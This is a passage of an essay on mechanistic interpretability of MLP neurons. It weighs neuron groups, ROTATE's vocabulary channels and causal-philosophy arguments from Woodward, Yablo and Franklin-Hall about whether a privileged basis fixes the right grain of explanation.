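where each column of Z gives the neurons' weights in one group and Y gives the strength of each group at each token. The strengths can't be negative, but the weights can. After each update, the method keeps only the 1% of weights in each group that are largest in size. In a Llama 3.1 8B layer, that is about 143 neurons.

Suppose two groups have weights (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2) on three neurons. If only the first group is present, with strength 3, the activations are (6, 3, 0). If both are present, each with strength 1, the activations are (2, 2, 2). The middle neuron belongs to both groups, so it might look polysemantic by itself, but the groups explain when and why it is active.

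To test whether groups affect the output, Shafran and colleagues amplified each one while Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 2B continued the words "I think that". They tried seven strengths in both directions and generated eight continuations for each strength and direction, or 112 per group. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the continuations expressed the group's concept and how fluent they were, and the researchers kept the best result. Groups did better than sparse autoencoder features in every tested layer. They often equalled or beat a supervised method that subtracts the average activity on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept.

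The groups had an advantage, though. They came from texts that the researchers had generated to illustrate particular concepts, whereas the features from public autoencoders were a random sample and may have included things that are hard to express in a continuation. The researchers also trained autoencoders on the same small dataset as the groups, but these had only 100 features each, and the researchers had trouble making them sparse without leaving many features unused. The comparison also didn't include single neurons, so it is unclear how much a group adds beyond its strongest neuron.

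An experiment on days of the week gives clearer evidence about the size of the units. The groups of neurons for the seven days shared a core, and each group also had some neurons of its own. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the shared neurons raised the scores of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by between 0.5 and 4.5 and lowered the scores of other days in 40 of 42 cases. "Tuesday" therefore corresponds to the shared neurons combined with a more specific set, rather than to a single neuron or a completely separate group.

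Shafran and colleagues applied the method again to the groups it had found in GPT-2 Small. Groups for single days merged into groups for the middle and end of the week, and then into a general group for days. They suggest that feature splitting in sparse autoencoders may reflect this kind of structure in the model instead of being only a side effect of training. The group sizes still depend partly on how many groups the researchers choose and what share of neurons they keep. They tested fewer than 500 groups per layer, and different random starting values might produce different groups.

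Only the rule that keeps the largest 1% of weights makes this method depend on the neuron axes. Because the weights in Z can be positive or negative, rotating A by a matrix R gives RA ≈ (RZ)Y, with the same strengths Y. Comparing the groups found before and after a rotation would therefore show whether the neuron axes help or whether any set of directions would work as well.

### Splitting a neuron into parts

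Other researchers look for units smaller than a neuron. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) introduce ROTATE, a method that divides a neuron's input or output weights into parts called vocabulary channels without running the model on any text. ROTATE uses the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores to measure how strongly a weight vector affects each token. These scores have high kurtosis if the vector affects a few tokens strongly and most others hardly at all. The researchers had noticed that neurons already known to promote a single concept tended to have unusually high kurtosis.

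ROTATE searches for a vector v that has high kurtosis K but stays close to w by minimising

−λ log(1 + K) + 1 − cos(w, v),

where λ sets the balance between the two aims. To get v, it reflects w in a plane that it adjusts during the search. A reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length, so only the cosine term keeps v related to the neuron. After finding one channel, ROTATE ignores the tokens that the channel affects most and searches again, 50 times in total.

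Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. They also report faithfulness and completeness, but define them quite differently from Arora and colleagues. Higher is better for both. Faithfulness is the share of channels for which sentences written to match the channel's description activate the neuron more than neutral sentences do. It ranged from 0.46 to 0.71, compared with 0.33 to 0.49 for the sparse autoencoder features most similar to the neuron's weights. To measure completeness, they gave a language model a text that strongly activated the neuron and asked it to pick the description of the matching channel from five options. The model chose correctly 49–60% of the time, compared with 36–49% for autoencoder features and 20% for guessing.

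They then removed channels from the neurons. Removing a channel from the gate weights nearly eliminated the gate's response to texts assigned to that channel and left its response to other texts almost unchanged. This sounds like strong evidence that the channels are separate causes, but it follows partly from how they assigned the texts. If v has length 1, removing it changes the gate's input from w · x to

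w · x − (w · v)(v · x).

Each text went to the channel with the largest v · x, which tends to make the subtracted term, (w · v)(v · x), large. For example, if w · x = 4, w · v = 0.8 and v · x = 5, the result is 0. If v · x is only 0.2, the result is 3.84. A similar pattern could appear even if the channels were a fairly arbitrary way to divide up w.

The test on output weights is more informative. The researchers inserted a neuron's output vector into the model in place of a token, prompted the model to repeat it, and counted which tokens appeared. Removing one channel from a neuron made that channel's tokens 87–90% less frequent, while removing a different channel from the same neuron made them 14–24% more frequent on average. A neuron can therefore promote several sets of tokens that researchers can suppress separately.

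ROTATE always searches 50 times, so the number of channels doesn't show how many functions a neuron has. Several channels might cover closely related words, which would be compatible with Cammarata's view that most neurons' poles mainly have one function. The channels seem to help describe neurons beyond their strongest activations. Avrahamy and colleagues compared descriptions built from channels with an established set based on the most strongly activating texts. For texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, a language model chose the channel-based description in 63–69% of comparisons.

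However, the channels in a neuron's input weights share one nonlinearity, so they don't act as independent smaller neurons. If one channel adds 3 to the gate's input and another subtracts 3, the gate receives 0 and the neuron adds nothing to the stream, even though the first channel's concept is present. Predicting what the neuron does therefore requires adding up all of its input before applying the nonlinearity.

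## Does a privileged basis settle the right grain of explanation?

Researchers have changed models' outputs by intervening on single neurons, on groups of neurons and on directions within one neuron's weights. All of these are causes of the output, so a successful intervention doesn't show which of them an explanation should cite. Two people could agree about what every neuron does and still disagree about which causes to cite. Philosophers of science face the same problem with ordinary causes, and their answers offer a way to test whether a privileged basis settles how fine or coarse the units of explanation should be.

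### Causes and interventions

In the philosopher James Woodward's interventionist account, a cause is something that would change the effect if someone manipulated it. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, gives the minimal condition that X causes Y in some background circumstances if, for some pair of values of X, an intervention changing X from one to the other would change Y. An intervention is an idealised experiment that sets X directly and affects Y only through X.

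Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, recommend this approach because decoding information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. They imagine throwing block letters into a pond and working out the word from the ripples. The ripples carry information about the word, but that doesn't mean the pond represents it. Ablation avoids this mistake because it tests what happens when an activation changes.

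The minimal condition for being a cause is very easy to meet, though. A component meets it if changing it from one value to another would change the output in at least one set of circumstances, so nearly every neuron, weight and direction in a model is a cause of something about its output. Choosing between them requires a further standard.

### Yablo's pigeon

In an example by Stephen Yablo, a pigeon has learned to peck at any shade of red and no other colour. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. "The target was red" seems to explain this better than "the target was scarlet". Yablo argues that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to account for it and no more. "Scarlet" is too specific because the pigeon would have pecked at a target of any other shade of red, and "coloured" is too general because it wouldn't have pecked at a target of a colour other than red.

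Woodward agrees that "scarlet" is the worse explanation but doesn't think it is false, since a blue target would have prevented the pecking. Its flaw is omitting that crimson would have worked just as well. Some explanations omit more than others, so proportionality is a matter of degree.

Woodward (2010) proposed that, ideally, different values of the cause should go with different values of the effect. This version has two counterexamples. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, invents a variable whose only two values, scarlet and cyan, match pecking and not pecking perfectly but leave out every other colour. Shapiro and Sober describe a case where X = 3 and X = 22 both produce Y = 6. It would be absurd to fault X = 3 as a cause of Y = 6 just because another value has the same effect.

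Woodward therefore revised the standard. When several explanations of the same effect meet the minimal condition, he holds that, other things being equal, we should prefer those that more fully represent how the effect depends on its causes.

Ablation has the same weakness as the scarlet–cyan variable because it compares only two values. If a neuron's activation is 7 and setting it to zero changes the model's answer, we still don't know whether setting it to 3 or 12 would also change it. Multiplying an activation by a range of numbers, as Arora and colleagues did with their "say a capital" neuron, shows more of how the answer depends on the activation.

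The revised standard also allows unnecessary detail, such as a list of hundreds of shades with a rule for which ones make the pigeon peck. Woodward considers this list less economical than "red" but no less proportional. Proportionality then allows coarse variables without requiring them. Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, isn't convinced that we should give up the idea that "red" is better than the list. For neural networks, this disagreement affects whether a long list of neurons with a correct formula can be as good an explanation as one coarser variable.

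Either way, the explanation has to include the formula. Richard Feynman helped create quantum electrodynamics, the theory that describes electrons, but said in the mid-1950s that he didn't understand superconductivity, which presumably follows from it. Woodward concludes from this that an explanation must show how the effect depends on its causes. By this standard, knowing that a model's answer follows in principle from its activations doesn't explain the answer.

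### The same system in different variables

Proportionality is a criterion for comparing variables that someone has already proposed. In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) observes that researchers who use different variables can reach different conclusions about what causes what, and assumes that some choices of variables are better than others.

The difficulty appears even in simple systems. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes considers two non-interacting particles on a line. We could describe them by their positions or, equally well, by their average position and the distance between them. If the particles are at 2 and 6, the average is 4 and the distance is 4. Moving the second particle to 10 changes one position, but it changes both the average, to 6, and the distance, to 8. The same action manipulates one variable in the first description and two in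 the second. As Spirtes points out, whether an action manipulates a particular set of variables depends on what other variables the description includes.

*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends an earlier result by Spirtes to linear structural equation models, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term. Two different sets of variables can describe the same causal system equally well, which suggests that no single set is correct. The title refers to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue", which applies to an object if it is green and examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need to mention a date to define "green".

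Eberhardt also asks whether being able to intervene, or preferring simpler causal systems, can help us choose between sets of variables. Intervening may not help much, because the definition of a direct cause already depends on the set, which determines what has to stay fixed. In another paper, Eberhardt quotes Woodward's 2003 definition, which says that X directly causes Z relative to a set of variables if intervening on X can change Z while all the others in the set stay fixed.

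Simplicity is more helpful in an MLP layer, because the layer is not linear. If two ReLU neurons have inputs z₁ and z₂, their activations are

h₁ = ReLU(z₁) and h₂ = ReLU(z₂),

while their difference is

d = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂).

Each neuron's equation contains one input, but the equation for d contains both, so the neurons are the simpler variables for describing how the layer computes its activations. This restates the symmetry result. But if a later unit reads d, then d is the simpler variable for describing what happens next. Choosing the simplest variables can therefore mean choosing neurons to describe the effects of the layer's inputs and other variables to describe the causes of later activity.

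### Franklin-Hall's objection

Franklin-Hall argues that interventionism can't explain why high-level explanations are sometimes better, because it accepts any variable with at least two values. This includes a variable whose values are scarlet and cyan, which is too specific. We could exclude it by requiring the cause variable to cover every way the effect might or might not come about, but this leads to explanations that are far too general.

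Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone feeds it, tickles its chin or stimulates its cerebellum. Preferring variables that cover more possibilities would then favor the wrong explanation. It would favor "red target or food or tickling or stimulation" over "red target", although the broader variable is clearly worse because we learn so little from it about what made the pigeon peck this time. Preferring stable relationships, which hold under many background conditions, doesn't solve the problem, because one can make the relationship as stable as possible by building the necessary conditions into the variable, such as enough light for the pigeon to see the target.

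A similar variable for a language model would be 1 for every pattern of activations that leads to the answer "Austin" and 0 for every other pattern. This variable would cover every possibility and perfectly predict whether the model answers "Austin", but it would not explain how the model reached that answer.

Blanchard replies that the more general explanation of the pecking lacks information that the "red" explanation contains, namely that changing only the colour would have stopped the pigeon. The more general explanation leaves open the possibility that the cause was food. The "red" explanation also contains all the information in the scarlet–cyan explanation and more, so an interventionist can prefer it to both. Woodward adds that the list of triggers can be treated as several variables instead of one with a long definition.

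Blanchard's reply works for the language model too. If an explanation includes an intermediate step for Texas, we know that replacing Texas with another state would change the answer. With the "Austin" variable, we know only that some change would alter it.

Although this answers the problem of excessive generality, it doesn't supply a list of variables. Franklin-Hall considers two ways to get one. The first is Campbell's pragmatic rule of preferring variables that people can currently manipulate. This makes sense for human behaviour, which is easier to change by talking to someone than by altering their brain. But it gives no reason to favour neurons in a language model, because researchers can set any direction in activation space just as precisely. The second is to allow only variables that are natural in some deeper sense. Franklin-Hall is wary of this because philosophers would probably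 have to copy the natural variables from whatever scientists already use. Defenders of neurons have a better answer, since a network's architecture seems to provide a list of natural variables.

### The argument from privilege to grain

The best argument that neurons are the right units has three premises. Neurons are parts of the model, so researchers don't have to invent them or choose how many there are. Researchers can set each neuron's activation while leaving the others alone. And the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which isn't true of arbitrary directions. So if any variables in the network are natural, neurons seem to be among them.

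To test whether this settles the grain of explanation, take two neurons that respond to three non-negative features:

h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b + c.

Suppose a later unit reads

h₁ − h₂ = a − c.

The table starts with a = 3, b = 4 and c = 1, then raises one feature at a time by 5. The last column shows what happens if the later unit reads only h₁.

| Change | h₁ | h₂ | Unit that reads h₁ − h₂ | Unit that reads h₁ |
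|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Raise a by 5 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Raise b by 5 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Raise c by 5 | 7 | 10 | −3 | 7 |

Raising b changes both neurons a lot but doesn't affect the unit that reads their difference. Both neurons meet the minimal condition for being causes, since changing either one alone would affect the unit. But the proportional cause is their difference, rather than either neuron alone. When the first neuron's activation is 7, the unit can read 2 or −3, and it can also read 2 when that activation is 12.

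One could cite both neurons along with the formula h₁ − h₂. By Woodward's revised standard, this would be as good as citing the difference, just as a complete list of shades is as good as "red". But this doesn't make either neuron an adequate explanation by itself, and the formula is still needed to identify which changes in the pair matter.

If the later unit reads only h₁, the first neuron is exactly the right cause. The neuron responds to both a and b, but this apparent polysemanticity doesn't count against it here, because the later unit reacts the same way whichever feature rises.

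The neurons, their input weights and the ReLU are identical in both cases, so the neuron axes are equally privileged. The right grain changes only because the later unit's weights differ. A privileged basis alone therefore can't settle the grain of explanation, which also depends on how later parts of the network use the activations.

The example doesn't support learned features as the right units instead. For the unit that reads the difference, raising a by 1 has the same effect as lowering c by 1. None of the three features alone is proportional to that effect.

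### Can one set a difference separately?

A defender of neurons might object that the difference isn't a proper target for an intervention, because there are many ways to change it. Dong's *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* examines this kind of ambiguity in interventions and what it implies for choosing variables.

The forum post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* uses the example of total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. If LDL and HDL affect heart disease differently, the effect of raising the total by 10 depends on which of them rises.

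The difference h₁ − h₂ doesn't have this problem for a unit that reads it, because raising h₁ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 2 have the same effect on that unit. They have different effects on a unit that reads h₁ alone, so "raise the difference by 2" is ambiguous for that unit. The same variable can therefore be suitable for explaining one effect and unsuitable for another.

Researchers can remove the ambiguity by also holding the two activations' sum fixed. For example, they could change the activations from (7, 5) to (8, 4), which raises the difference from 2 to 4 and keeps the sum at 12. Neurons still have a small advantage, because two ReLU activations can be any pair of non-negative numbers, whereas their difference can never be larger in size than their sum. This makes neurons easier to treat as independent variables, but it doesn't make them proportional to what a later unit does.

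### What the nonlinearity does settle

The nonlinearity gives a better argument against units that are too fine. If a ReLU neuron's input is −1 or −5, its activation is 0 and it adds nothing to the stream in either case. The two inputs are like two shades of red for the pigeon. The separate products of weights and stream coordinates are finer still, and they affect the neuron's activation only through their sum.

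Woodward calls details conditionally irrelevant to an effect if changing them makes no difference to it once we fix a coarser variable. We never need anything finer than the neurons' activations to explain what an MLP layer adds to the residual stream.

Whether a single coordinate can show what a ReLU layer ignores depends on the axes. Suppose two neurons' inputs change from (−1, 2) to (−5, 2). ReLU maps both pairs to (0, 2), so the layer ignores the change in the first neuron's input. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the inputs become about (−2.1, 0.7) and (−4.9, −2.1). Both coordinates now differ, and neither shows by itself that the layer ignores the change.

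The nonlinearity doesn't rule out units coarser than neurons. Later layers receive only the sum of the neurons' output vectors, each scaled by its neuron's activation, so activations that produce the same sum have the same effect on the rest of the model. The coarsest variable that preserves all of the layer's effects is this sum, a vector in the residual stream, where the architecture doesn't privilege any axes.

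Some effects may allow even coarser variables. Woodward's standard applies to a chosen effect, and the choice depends partly on what the researcher wants to know. The neuron that adds "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author is close to the right grain for explaining why that name became more likely, but not for explaining which of the two contexts led to it. A shared group of neurons may best explain why a model mentions a day of the week, while explaining why it says "Tuesday" requires more specific neurons. Once the researcher has chosen the effect, the network's weights and activations determine what that effect depends on.

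### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, provide a way to state this question without choosing a basis in advance. They treat the network as a detailed causal model, with a variable for each activation and a rule for computing it. A proposed explanation is a simpler causal model, and it is faithful if interventions on its variables have the same results as the corresponding interventions on the network.

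Ordinary interventions replace a variable's value completely, so it is hard to change information that several neurons encode together without disturbing whatever else they encode. Geiger and colleagues therefore extend the theory to interventions that modify how the network computes a variable instead of replacing its value. One useful version is the distributed interchange intervention, in which researchers translate the activations into new variables, replace one of these with its value from another input, and translate the result back into activations.

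In the two-neuron example, the new variables could be the difference d = h₁ − h₂ and the sum s = h₁ + h₂. The starting activations (7, 5) give d = 2 and s = 12. Suppose a second input has a = 6, b = 0 and c = 1, so the activations are (6, 1), with d = 5 and s = 7. If we replace only d in the first run with its value from the second, we get d = 5 and s = 12, which corresponds to activations (8.5, 3.5). The unit that reads the difference gets 5, as it would for the second input. If we replace only h₁ instead, the activations are (6, 5) and the unit gets 1, which matches neither input.

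For a unit that reads only h₁, the results are reversed. Replacing h₁ gives the expected 6, while replacing d gives 8.5. So the same procedure can favour a neuron or a combination of neurons, depending on how the network uses them.

Translating (h₁, h₂) into (d, s) loses no information, because h₁ = (s + d)/2 and h₂ = (s − d)/2. The explanation becomes simpler only when it leaves something out. Geiger and colleagues divide this simplification into dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. Here one could drop s. If the later unit also applies a ReLU to d, one could merge all negative values of d, as "red" merges many shades.

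But passing the test doesn't show that a variable is a good one to use in an explanation. The variable for all activation patterns that lead to "Austin" would also pass, since setting it to 1 or 0 would have the predicted effect on whether the model says "Austin". Causal abstraction can show whether a proposed explanation is faithful to the network, but researchers still need a reason to choose one set of variables over another.

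### What makes a good mediator

In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) compare the units that interpretability researchers use, which they call mediators because the input affects the output through them. They distinguish these units by how fine-grained they are, whether they are causal bottlenecks, and whether they are native to the model or researchers need a separate module to find them.

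A full layer's output is a causal bottleneck because all information has to pass through it. If researchers replace it with the output for another input, the model behaves as if it had received that input. This shows that the layer matters but reveals little about how. Neurons are much finer units, and researchers can test them one by one. Groups of neurons can capture more than single neurons, but n neurons form 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups, far too many to test in a large layer. There are infinitely many directions, so finding useful ones usually requires a training procedure, which may pick up concepts that the model doesn't use.

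Mueller and colleagues want an explanation that people can understand and that is faithful to the model, uses as little of the network as possible, covers a wide range of data and captures little besides the behaviour of interest. They consider neurons useful for locating a behaviour or testing a specific hypothesis, but less useful for explaining behaviour because many are polysemantic. To explain behaviour, they recommend starting with directions, which tend to be easier to interpret but may be less faithful.

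Their assessment is only partly relevant to MLP neurons. They use "neuron" for any coordinate of an activation vector, including those of the residual stream, so their assessment covers both privileged and unprivileged axes. It also predates the small circuits of MLP neurons that Arora and colleagues published in 2026, since the journal accepted the survey in September 2025.

Being native to the model also distinguishes neurons from directions less clearly than it seems to. Mueller and colleagues note that the coefficients that combine neurons into a direction are not part of the original model. This is true of directions that a sparse autoencoder learns, but in the two-neuron example the coefficients 1 and −1 are the later unit's weights, so they are part of the original model.

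Transformers contain similar directions. Let r be the input weights of a later neuron. Ignoring normalisation and anything that happens in between, the earlier layer's direct contribution to that neuron's input is

r · (W_out h) = (W_outᵀ r) · h.

The vector W_outᵀ r is a direction in the space of the earlier neurons' activations that can be calculated from the model's weights without any training. Like h₁ − h₂, it is proportional to this direct effect. It usually mixes many neurons. Every later neuron has such a direction, so restricting explanations to native units leaves far more candidates than the neurons alone.

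### Neurons as parts of a mechanism

Even if a coarser variable best explains what a network does, neurons may be the right parts for explaining how the network does it. Millière and Buckner say that a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, what they can do, how they interact and how their organisation produces the behaviour.

Franklin-Hall separates this from the choice between "red" and "scarlet", which describe the same property in more or less detail. Explaining a car's acceleration by its engine parts, by contrast, describes a mechanism that an explanation citing only the accelerator pedal treats as a black box. The engine explanation can answer more questions, including what would happen if the connection between pedal and acceleration broke.

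The same is true of the two neurons. If a researcher sets h₂ to zero, the unit that received the difference now receives h₁ = a + b, so its value rises from 2 to 7 and begins to depend on b. It did not depend on b before only because the two neurons' responses to b cancelled. A researcher could predict this change from the two neurons but not from their difference alone.

A description using both the difference and the sum contains the same information, so it could make the same prediction. Neurons are better parts because one can remove them individually. Deleting a neuron means deleting one row of W_in and one column of W_out, which leaves a smaller layer of the same kind. Removing the difference direction changes W_out, but the layer still has to compute both neurons. The privileged basis supports neurons here because each has its own input weights, nonlinearity and output vector.

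Mechanisms for real behaviours can be enormous when described at this level, like the 100,000 connections in Arora and colleagues' account of subject–verb agreement. Woodward would not reject an explanation just because it was too long for a human to follow, since it can still show how an effect depends on its causes. Mueller and colleagues include human understanding among their criteria for explaining behaviour, and by that standard a correct list of 100,000 connections still needs coarser variables.
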